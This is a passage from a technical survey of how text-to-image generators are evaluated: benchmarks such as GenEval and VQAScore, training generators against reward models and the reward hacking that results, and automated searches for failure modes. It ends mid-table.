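An object detector draws a box around each object and traces its outline. GenEval ignores detections with a confidence below 0.3. For counting prompts it raises this threshold to 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many copies of the same object.

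To check a colour, the software crops the picture to the object's box and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the closest of ten colours. Cropping and greying the background raised chance-corrected agreement with people on the colour prompts from 0.32 to 0.45, compared with 0.55 between people.

For positions, the software compares the centres of the two boxes. If y is the distance of a centre from the top of the picture and h is the height of a box, object B counts as above object A when:

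y_B < y_A − 0.1 × (h_A + h_B)

If the cow and the sheep are each 200 pixels tall, the centre of the cow has to be more than 40 pixels higher than the centre of the sheep. A cow in mid-jump would pass, but so would a cow standing on a hill in the background.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The overall score gives the six tasks equal weight:

GenEval = (1/6) × Σ (share of images in task k that pass every check)

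Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched theirs 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. On the 860 images where all five people agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIPScore's figures were slightly lower, at 80% and 87%, after the researchers had tuned its pass threshold separately for each task. GenEval did better on the harder tasks, such as counting, position and attribute binding, while CLIPScore did slightly better on single objects and colours.

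The position rule can fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, an example from Kamath and colleagues, because the table's box reaches from the tabletop to the floor and surrounds the suitcase. Suppose the picture shows a 75 cm high table from the side, with a 55 cm suitcase under it. Their centres are 37.5 cm and 27.5 cm above the floor, a difference of 10 cm, but the rule requires more than 13 cm. Any suitcase at least two-thirds as tall as the table would also fail.

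The other tools also make typical errors. The detector may draw a single box around three cows standing close together, and background visible through a hole in an object can cause errors in the colour check. The detector also does worse on clip art than on photographs.

GenEval's separate checks show which errors a generator tends to make. IF-XL, the best model in the original study with an overall score of 0.61, tended to put the first object in the prompt on the left, even when the prompt specified a different position. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the colours of two objects. None of the models got more than 15% of the position prompts right. Developers later used GenEval as a training reward as well as a test, and scores have risen substantially. *RAISE* (2026), which refines images at generation time without further training, reports an overall score of 0.94.

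### T2I-CompBench: a different tool for each kind of atom

T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, covers more kinds of atom than GenEval. The original version had 6,000 prompts. The expanded version, *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), has 8,000, split evenly among eight groups: colour, shape, texture, 2D position, 3D position, other relations, number, and complex combinations. Each group has 700 training prompts and 300 test prompts.

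*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive* (2024) describes several scoring tools that the benchmark uses. A VLM called BLIP-VQA checks colours, shapes and textures. CLIP similarity and larger VLMs are among the options for scoring relations other than position. A "3-in-1" score for complex prompts combines CLIP, BLIP-VQA and an object detector.

CLIP is a poor choice for checking an action such as jumping because it makes little use of word order. If the prompt asks for three pink pigs jumping over a sheep, a picture of the sheep jumping over the pigs could score almost as well as a correct one.

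*A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) also criticizes the prompts because five of the original six categories each test a single kind of atom, whereas real requests often mix several. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), for example, reports results on T2I-CompBench alongside GenEval, TIFA and DSG.

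### VQAScore: one question for the whole prompt

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, stopped splitting the prompt. Their method gives a VLM the picture and a single question: "Does this figure show 'three pink pigs jumping over a sheep'? Please answer yes or no." A VLM calculates a probability for every possible next word before it produces one, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

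VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

If the VLM gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, the image scores 0.8. An image that barely gets a "yes" therefore scores lower than one that clearly deserves it, whereas TIFA and DSG count both the same.

Any VLM that provides these probabilities will work, but Lin and colleagues also trained their own, CLIP-FlanT5. Many VLMs process the picture before the question, so the question can't affect how they encode the picture. In CLIP-FlanT5, the picture and the question can each affect how the other is encoded.

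Lin and colleagues used TIFA's 160 prompts to measure how often a score matched human ratings on which of two images fit its prompt better, or on whether they tied. VQAScore matched the human ratings on 71.2% of pairs, and DSG with the same VLM on 61.4%. The gap was wider on Winoground, which pairs captions that use the same words in a different order. On the group score, Winoground's strictest measure, VQAScore got 46.0% of examples right, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore and 85.5% for people.

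A low VQAScore doesn't show what is wrong with the image. A score of 0.4 could mean that there are only two pigs, that the pigs are brown or that the VLM doesn't reliably recognize jumping. The method's developers acknowledge that it can miss small visual details and misread ambiguous prompts. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Across 16 wordings, the Winoground group score ranged from 40.8% to 46.5% with CLIP-FlanT5, but from 18.2% to 35.0% with another VLM, LLaVA-1.5.

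### One question or many

Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt loses the connections between its parts. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG's questions included "Is the someone happy?" and "Is there another person?". A picture in which the angry person holds the phone could get a "yes" to both. The pig prompt has a similar problem, because "Are the pigs pink?" has no clear answer if only one of the three is pink.

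VQAScore differs from DSG in two ways, since it asks one question and also uses a probability instead of a plain answer. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by testing all four combinations on Winoground with CLIP-FlanT5. The table gives the group scores, for which random guessing would get 16.7%:

| Questions | Plain answer | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| DSG's separate questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
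| One question with the whole prompt | 15.3% | 46.0% |

Much of VQAScore's advantage comes from using the probability of a "yes" instead of the plain answer. Doing the same with DSG's questions nearly tripled their result, while a single question with a plain answer did no better than chance. Plain answers do especially badly on Winoground because the right pairing has to score higher than the wrong one, and two images that both get a "yes" are tied. But the single question did clearly better than DSG's questions when both used probabilities, which supports the argument that splitting a prompt into several questions loses information.

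The evidence from ordinary prompts is less clear. On TIFA's prompts, with InstructBLIP as the VLM, VQAScore matched human judgments on more pairs than DSG (70.1% against 61.8%), but DSG's scores had a higher linear correlation with human ratings (0.63 against 0.59).

The largest early test was GenAI-Bench. Li, Lin and colleagues used it in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* to compare automatic scores with human ratings. Its 1,600 prompts come from professional designers, who used ChatGPT to suggest variants. The team wanted to avoid the faults of prompts generated by software with little supervision. In T2I-CompBench, for example, 40% of the template-based texture prompts use the word "metallic", and one prompt written by ChatGPT includes the phrase "a natural symbol of rebirth and renewal", which no one can check in a picture.

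About half the GenAI-Bench prompts also require counting, comparison, negation or similar reasoning. Three people rated each output of six image generators and four video generators from 1 to 5. The best model, DALL-E 3, averaged 4.3 on the basic prompts and 3.4 on the advanced ones. The automatic scores agreed with people on the following shares of image pairs:

| Score | Agreement with people |
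|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.9% |
| DSG | 54.2% |
| PickScore | 57.7% |
| VQAScore | 63.1% |

DSG and VQAScore used the same VLM here, so a better model doesn't explain the gap between them. Li and colleagues also used VQAScore to choose between images. Keeping the highest-scoring of several images generated for a prompt raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points for both DALL-E 3 and SDXL, two to three times the gain from choosing with DSG or PickScore.

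GenAI-Bench is good evidence that VQAScore was the better of these scores for complex prompts in 2024, although largely the same team developed the score, its VLM and the benchmark. It is weaker evidence against splitting prompts, because DSG again used plain answers rather than probabilities. Gecko, which also splits the prompt but uses probabilities, did about as well as VQAScore in its developers' own tests. Later audits found that GenEval had drifted away from human judgement. Kamath and colleagues also reported that Soft-TIFA, which combines probabilities for the separate atoms, matched human judgement better than VQAScore did.

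## Training a generator against its own score, from 2023

Using a score such as VQAScore to choose the best of several finished images leaves the generator unchanged. From 2023, researchers also trained generators to raise a score, using it as a reward. This is a hard test of the score because training moves a generator towards whatever the score overrates, and can lead it to produce images unlike any on which the score was validated. Researchers usually validate a score on images from ordinary generators.

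Suppose training changes only the vividness of the colours, x. True quality is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and the score overstates it by 2x. As x goes from 0 to 1, quality rises from 0 to 1 and the score from 0 to 3. As x goes from 1 to 2, the score rises further to 4 but quality falls back to 0, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell when quality starts to fall.

### How a generator learns from a reward

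The aim is to maximize the average reward over prompts and seeds. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, did this by treating denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre it has predicted, so software can calculate how probable that step was. Their method, DDPO, generates images, scores the finished ones and changes the model's weights in this direction:

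gradient = average of [ reward of final image × Σ gradient of log p(step) ]

DDPO makes the steps that lead to high-scoring images more probable. It needs only the reward, not how the reward was calculated, so even an image's file size can be a reward. Black and colleagues trained some models to produce images that compress to small files and others to produce images that compress badly. A higher reward is always a better result if small files are all the developer wants.

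That is not true of another of their rewards, the LAION aesthetics predictor, which is a simple formula applied to CLIP embeddings and fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Raters gave their highest marks mostly to artworks, so a generator can raise its score by making every picture look like a painting.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more direct method, DRaFT. Most reward models are neural networks, so software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. DRaFT carries this calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Going back through only the last of 50 steps improved the score most for a given amount of computation. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

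Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 common animals. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. The side effects depended on the reward. For example, HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photographic. Clark and colleagues consider such failures useful because they show how the reward differs from what the developer wanted, and a faster training method shows this sooner.

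### An early benchmark for rewards

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether the available rewards were accurate enough to train on. Their benchmark, TIA2, has 550 prompts with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images each. Three people labelled every image as a good or bad match for its prompt, and the majority label was "good" for 42% of images. The table gives each reward's AUROC, averaged over prompts:

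| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

When Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 too long on any of the first four rewards, its images became less faithful and less realistic. The decline was worst with rewards that matched human judgments poorly.

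TextNorm is their remedy. It compares the reward for the real prompt with the rewards the same image would get for similar but wrong prompts:

TextNorm = exp(r₀/τ) / [ exp(r₀/τ) + Σ exp(rⱼ/τ) ]

Here r₀ is the reward for the real prompt, each rⱼ is the reward for a wrong one, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. For example, if an image gets r/τ = 2 for both the real prompt, "two dogs", and a wrong one, "three dogs", the reward doesn't distinguish the two prompts, and the result is 0.5. If the image gets 0 for "three dogs" instead, the result is 0.88.

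The version in the table also combines ImageReward with PickScore, which accounts for most of the improvement. Across all prompts, the comparison with wrong prompts raised PickScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.822. In human evaluation, generators trained with TextNorm won twice as often on faithfulness as those trained with the original rewards. However, TIA2 contains only images from a generator not yet trained on these rewards, so a high AUROC there doesn't guarantee that a reward will still be accurate on the images that training produces.

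### What four rewards did to one generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, a model of human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
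- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training, they also tracked scores they were not training on. Training on a single reward raised its own score and closely related ones, but usually lowered others. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered the scores for human preference, beauty and technical quality. Training on HPS raised preference and beauty scores, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent improvement in any run. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

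Training against HPS produced oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, while training against Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Every run also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the reward model's gradients, so reward hacking can occur without them. Some researchers had suspected that methods like DRaFT were more prone to reward hacking because they use those gradients.

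To find out why no reward had prevented the artifacts, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had a clean image and an image with an artifact, both for the same prompt. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
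| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Similar accuracies in this table can reflect different weaknesses. With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the results for HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance. ORM and Grounding DINO were usually right when they gave the two images different scores, but they tied on more than 70% of pairs. This is unsurprising, since an object detector can still identify a warped tennis racket as a tennis racket. MANIQA, a measure of technical image quality, and the aesthetic score are more worrying as rewards, because they gave the damaged image the higher score in about 60% of pairs.

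Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward. They ask a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The VLM needs no training. Instead, software repeatedly rewrote the question to separate about 200 labelled images more accurately. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

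Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. GPT-4o rated the realism of the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge:

| Training reward | Small model | Small model, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
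| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, though it often lowered the aesthetic rating somewhat when HPS was one of the rewards. But the judges in this test, and in a second one on another benchmark, were also automatic. A VLM judge may miss the same artifacts as the VLM behind the reward, so human comparisons would be stronger evidence. The table also complicates the account of reward hacking, because GPT-4o rated the small model's images as more realistic than before, artifacts included, with every reward. It rated the large model's images as less realistic only when HPS or Grounding DINO was used alone.

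### Unrequested people, styles and text

Other teams found that training a generator on a reward can change what it adds to a picture unprompted. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own preference model as the reward, using a fast version of Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO is a 2025 reinforcement learning method for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. It generates a group of images for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from the seed to the picture, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness along the way to create alternatives to compare.

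Late in training, the generator began putting people into scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. It also drifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt asked for realism. Kao, Huo and colleagues saw a similar problem in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) after 500 steps of training on HPSv3. The prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, but the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

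In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the style drifted the other way, toward photorealism. The team, which included people from the company that runs the Arena rankings, trained the open model FLUX.2-dev with a reward based on about 5 million Arena votes. They examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems. The generator made photorealistic images even when the prompt asked for a cartoon or a storybook illustration, and it added garbled writing, for instance on a napkin, when the prompt asked for no text.

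One generator drifted towards anime and another towards photographs, so training on preferences does not generally lead to either style. The style probably depends on the reward, its data and the base model. Most of these changes are shifts in defaults, so they are rarely visible in a single picture.

### Staying close to the base model

A common safeguard is to penalize the generator for moving away from the model it started as, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

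objective = average reward − β × KL( trained model ‖ base model )

A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of each image is proportional to:

base probability × exp( reward / β )

Suppose 2% of the base model's images contain garbled text, and the reward model scores those images 2 points higher than the rest. The share of images with garbled text rises to 13% with β = 1 and to 53% with β = 0.5. The penalty therefore limits how far a flaw spreads but doesn't correct the reward, and it limits real improvements in the same way.

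Liu and colleagues used PickScore as a separate check, since they weren't training on it. It rose at first along with the reward they were training on, then stalled or fell. In Flow-GRPO, a KL penalty and limits on the size of each update delayed reward hacking. Continued training on ordinary images also delayed it in a gradient-based method.

### Combining several rewards

Another approach is to train on several rewards together, so a trick that raises one score is likely to lower another. Hong and colleagues found that adding Grounding DINO to HPS helped only partly, and that neither reward penalized artifacts.

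Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured how rewards conflict. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while two preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The usual solution is to train on a weighted sum of rewards, but a large gain on one can then outweigh losses on the rest. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat the base model's on all four of their rewards, and the share that do worse on all four. If each reward were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, each share would be 6.25%.

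| Training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Better on HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS alone | 88.3% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 86.0% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 61.7% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. They generate 50 images with the base model and keep the reward scores on the Pareto front, the best available trade-offs between the rewards. The generator trains towards those scores instead of raising every reward without limit. They reason that some prompts can't produce a very high score legitimately, so pushing for one encourages reward hacking. GPT-4o also checks the images at intervals for signs of this. If it finds any, the software drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5%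 of the time.

Ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. The method won 76% of comparisons with the base model and 80% of those with the weighted sum. This suggests that training on the weighted sum had not improved the images and had perhaps made them worse. The method won just 61% of comparisons with a generator trained only on HP, the most accurate of the four rewards. Adding weak rewards to a good one may therefore make the images worse.

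### Replacing one score with explicit rules

A single preference score doesn't show a developer what it rewards. Kao and colleagues replace it with a short list of written rules, called rubrics. A VLM looks at 256 pairs of images with known human preferences, explains each choice and turns the explanations into general rules. A second step gives each rule a weight and removes those that don't help to predict the preferences. The software then collects the pairs that the list still gets wrong and writes new rules for them. The final reward is a weighted sum:

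reward = Σ weight of rule j × P( "yes" | rule j, prompt, image )

Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using either HPSv3 or rules learned from HPSv3's preference data as the reward. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a test of prompt faithfulness, training with HPSv3 lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training with the rules raised it to 62.7. On another benchmark, TIIF, both rewards improved the score, but the rules improved it more.

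Annotators also tended to prefer the rule-trained generator. Thirty of them saw four images for each of 20 prompts and picked its image as the best 44.8% of the time, when chance would be 25%. The reported margin of error, about four points either way, treats all 600 choices as independent, but they cover only 20 prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### Detecting known failures

Ban and colleagues combined a preference reward with two checklists. They used the first to check whether an image contained everything the prompt requested, and the second to check whether it added anything unwanted. They applied the second only when the prompt called for strict adherence, because a prompt for an Impressionist country road, for example, leaves room for unrequested details such as flowers.

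They then built detectors for the failures they had seen. A VLM can identify garbled text from a single image, but judging whether a style has become too photographic is harder, so the VLM compares the image with one that the frozen base model made for the same prompt. It does this in both orders to cancel any effect of position.

When a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward:

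new reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

z is the preference reward relative to the average, and v is 1 if a detector has found a fault and 0 otherwise. An attractive image with z = 1.5 and garbled text gets 0, while an unattractive one with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5. The generator earns nothing extra for passing the check, so it has less to gain from fooling the detector. When Ban and colleagues added the detectors' results to the reward as a bonus instead, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained model's image over the base model's 52.6% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

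The table gives the same win rate for each stage of the work, with GPT-5.4 as a second judge:

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Preference, checklists and detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the models with and without detectors | 66.0% | 57.2% |

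The checklists made the largest difference. The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they increased the share of wins due to clean text from 3% to 9%. Averaging the weights of the models with and without detectors gave the best result.

Live voting on the Arena site supports the main finding. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 without the detectors and to 1,202 for the averaged model. The total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of votes against the base model. The 12-point difference between those two versions is within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that the detectors helped.

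### Choosing a held-out measure

These votes are a good check on whether the generator had exploited flaws in the reward model, because real people cast them. They are a weaker check on whether the reward measured the right thing, since the reward model was trained on earlier votes from the same site. If Arena voters tend to overlook a fault, neither the reward nor the final test will detect it.

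The same problem affects automatic scores. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, the aesthetic score also rose, and when they trained the larger Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO, ORM rose too. The images were filling with artifacts in both cases, but a developer who had held out only the related score would have seen its rise as independent confirmation of progress. A useful held-out measure has to catch flaws that the reward misses. It could be a count of the requested objects if the reward is a preference model, or a human rating of realism if the reward is an object detector. Liu and colleagues' check with PickScore did reveal a problem, but PickScore is also a preference model, so it could have missed a flaw that both it and the reward score too highly.

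Faithfulness scores mostly check for what the prompt requested and ignore what the generator added. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such additions in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. Their generators learned from a VLM's corrections instead of a reward. After a failed image, the VLM wrote a fuller description of the intended picture, and the generator learned to behave as if it had received that description. To bias the VLM, the researchers instructed it to include warm sunset light in every description. They then had another VLM check how many of the generator's images showed a sunset.

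With two existing training methods, the share of images with sunsets rose from 1–3% to between 82% and nearly 100%, depending on the generator. Soft-TIFA doesn't penalize unrequested lighting, and Qwen-Image's score on it rose from 31.8 to 37.6 with one of these methods despite the sunsets. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing each description with a copy that differed only in the mistaken detail, such as "three monkeys" instead of "four monkeys". The generator learned from the difference between the two, so the sunset in both cancelled out. Sunsets stayed at 1–2% of images, and Qwen-Image's Soft-TIFA score reached 49.3.

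A probe like this takes little work, since it needs only one question about each image before and after training. But the researchers knew to ask about sunsets because they had planted them.

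## Searching for failures instead of averaging scores, from 2023

An average score can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for. If 1% of a benchmark's prompts contain the word "without" and a generator gets all of them wrong, its score falls by only one point. An average can also give a serious error the same weight as a trivial one. A road-safety picture that shows a car running a red light may lose no more points than a picture that shows a car in the wrong colour. Some failures are common, but only on one kind of prompt. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that the open model Flux got 51% of images right on average, but 93% when prompts gave objects particular colours and 0% when they called for a long written text.

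A fixed test uses prompts that someone chose in advance and estimates how often a generator fails on them. A search uses each result to decide what to try next. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which tests language models, describes this as finding the way of choosing tests that will:

maximize E[ U(failures found) ], using at most T tests

E is the expected value. U increases with the number of distinct failure modes (recurring patterns of error) and the number of examples of each. *FailureAtlas* (2025) similarly explores text-to-image models automatically. Most methods for image generators are simpler. They search a collection of sentences or a set of seeds, or they test a list of suspected failures.

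### MultiMon: different meanings, same encoding

If a generator's text encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embedding, the rest of the generator can hardly tell them apart. When the prompts mean different things, at least one of the pictures will probably be wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this to find failures without generating any pictures, which can take over a minute each. Their system, MultiMon, has three steps:

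1. Software compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, provided that a separate language encoder gives them a similarity below 0.7. One such pair is "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups".
2. GPT-4 reads the pairs and describes the general patterns behind them, such as ignoring negation.
3. GPT-4 writes new pairs that fit each description.

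From COCO captions and one other collection of sentences, GPT-4 identified 14 patterns, including failures to encode negation, quantity, position and who is doing what to whom. To test the descriptions, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new sentence pairs for each pattern. For 12 of the 14 patterns, the two sentences also had very similar CLIP embeddings in at least half of the new pairs. When the researchers left out the 150 original pairs and asked language models to guess CLIP's weaknesses, the models named only two of the 14.

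The team then checked whether these prompts produced wrong images. They took 100 of MultiMon's pairs and 100 from a baseline that started with random COCO captions, and gave each pair to one of four generators. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the baseline's. Some of those pairs may have had only one wrong image, so as few as 40% of the images from MultiMon's prompts may have been wrong.

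Many failures also occurred in generators with other text encoders. The researchers tried 27 prompts from their own figures on DeepFloyd IF, which uses the T5 encoder, and on DALL-E 3. About 70% failed on each, although the team had picked these prompts to illustrate failures. When the researchers ran the whole procedure on T5, they found eight patterns of failure, including confusion over ambiguous pronouns, which did not affect CLIP.

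An evaluator can direct the search towards serious failures by keeping only sentence pairs on a chosen subject. For self-driving cars, MultiMon found five patterns of failure, and prompts based on its findings produced images of a car in the wrong lane and a stop sign in place of a yield sign. But MultiMon can find only failures that begin in the text encoder, so it would not detect extra fingers or a tendency to draw every doctor as a man.

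### TIAM: the same prompts with 64 seeds

Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues (2023), in *TIAM*, varied the seed instead of the wording. They combined 24 kinds of object into 552 prompts of the form "a photo of a lion and a bear", counting each order separately, and generated every prompt with the same 64 seeds. That makes 35,328 images per model. An object detector checked whether both objects were present, and the score is the share of images that passed:

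TIAM = average over prompts and seeds of [ every requested object is present ]

The table gives the results in percent. Attend-and-Excite is an add-on that steers generation so that the model does not ignore a requested object.

| Model | One object requested | Two requested, both present | First-named object present | Second-named object present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98 | 41 | 80 | 60 |
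| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Attend-and-Excite | 96 | 64 | 85 | 75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 99 | 61 | 83 | 78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 with Attend-and-Excite | 98 | 65 | 84 | 80 |
| unCLIP | 95 | 50 | 77 | 71 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 99 | 62 | 86 | 76 |

Every model drew the first-named object more often than the second. This may be partly because CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so its encoding of an early word contains nothing about later ones. But DeepFloyd IF has the same bias, and its text encoder, T5, processes the whole prompt at once. Grimal and colleagues suggest that captions in the training data usually mention the most important thing first, but they did not test this.

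Grimal and colleagues then averaged the results for each seed over all 552 prompts. The gap between a model's best and worst seeds was larger than the gaps between the models' overall scores. If seeds made no difference, chance would move each seed's average by only about four percentage points either way. A seed that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another, so giving every model the same seed does not make a comparison fair. The researchers recommend at least 32 images per prompt.

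Stable Diffusion 1.4 also often failed when prompts specified colours. It drew the requested object for 95% of prompts such as "a photo of a green giraffe", but only about 45% of those objects had the right colour. When prompts asked for two objects, specifying colours lowered the share of images containing both objects, in any colour, from 40% to 18%. An average over mixed prompts would not show that specifying a colour can cause the model to omit an object.

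TIAM's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the judgements of 57 people, compared with 0.47 for CLIP. The test used only 32 images, so TIAM's true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.66 to 0.91. TIAM also ignores extra objects, so a picture with a lion, a bear and an unrequested zebra passes.

### Locating and describing the error

When an image generated from the prompt "a lion and a bear" scores zero, the score doesn't show whether the bear is missing or has merged with the lion. In *Mismatch Quest*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2023) trained a VLM to describe the error in a sentence, quote the part of the prompt that the image contradicts and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. For the prompt "a toddler in a striped onesie", the model might report that the toddler is wearing a striped sweatshirt.

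For training, Gordon and colleagues needed millions of mismatched images and captions with explanations. They started with more than a million images with matching captions and made the captions wrong, rather than collecting bad images. A language model changed one object, attribute, action or relation in each caption and wrote the explanation. A second model removed changes that did not contradict the original caption, and an object detector drew the box. This produced 3 million examples. In a manual check of 300, 91% were sound.

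Three annotators unanimously approved each of the 2,008 examples in the test set. They disagreed on or rejected about a third of the candidates, so the remaining ones may be easier than average. People then rated 250 outputs from each of six models. They accepted 75.7% of the explanations, 80.1% of the quotations and 63.5% of the boxes from PaLI-X, the best of the trained models. The rates for LLaVA 1.5, which did not have this training, were 29.9%, 5.1% and 16.2%. On 100 generated images from research papers and Reddit, PaLI-X's rates were slightly lower, at 71%, 80% and 60%.

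PaLI-X often reported only one error when a picture had several, probably because each training caption contained only one error. It also drew boxes for missing objects. For example, when the prompt asked for a horse and a dog but the picture showed only a horse, it put a box around the horse.

In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had people locate the errors in generated images. Their benchmark has 3,600 test cases, 100 for each combination of six tasks and six kinds of image. The tasks include editing an existing picture and combining several reference pictures. Three annotators rated each output for beauty, coherence, visual defects and how well it matched the prompt. They also marked missing or distorted objects on a list generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and selected the faulty regions of the image.

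On a scale from 0 to 1, the 14 models averaged about 0.78 for artworks and photographs but only about 0.55 for screenshots and information graphics. Typical errors included pie charts whose percentages didn't add up to 100 and receipts with the wrong total. Editing scored about 0.1 lower than generation. Some editing models ignored the picture they were given and made a new one. OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit did this in 17% of cases, and IC-Edit in 0.6%. A developer could not tell from a low editing average whether the model was changing too much or too little.

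Gemini also rated the images. Its ratings of how well they matched the prompt correlated with human ratings slightly better than individual people's did (0.70 against 0.67). Its ratings of visual defects correlated less well than people's (0.59 against 0.64) and were more lenient, so it is a weaker substitute for the annotators who marked faulty regions. All the open models ran with a single seed, 42. Grimal and colleagues' results suggest that this seed could have helped some models and hurt others, so small gaps between the models' scores are weak evidence that one is better than another.

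### FineGRAIN: 27 named failures

Hayes and colleagues began with users' complaints about image generators and sorted them into 27 failure modes. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each and generated more than 3,750 images with five open models. People marked every image as a success or a failure. The table gives the percentage of successes for three of the models on some of the failure modes:

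| Failure mode | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
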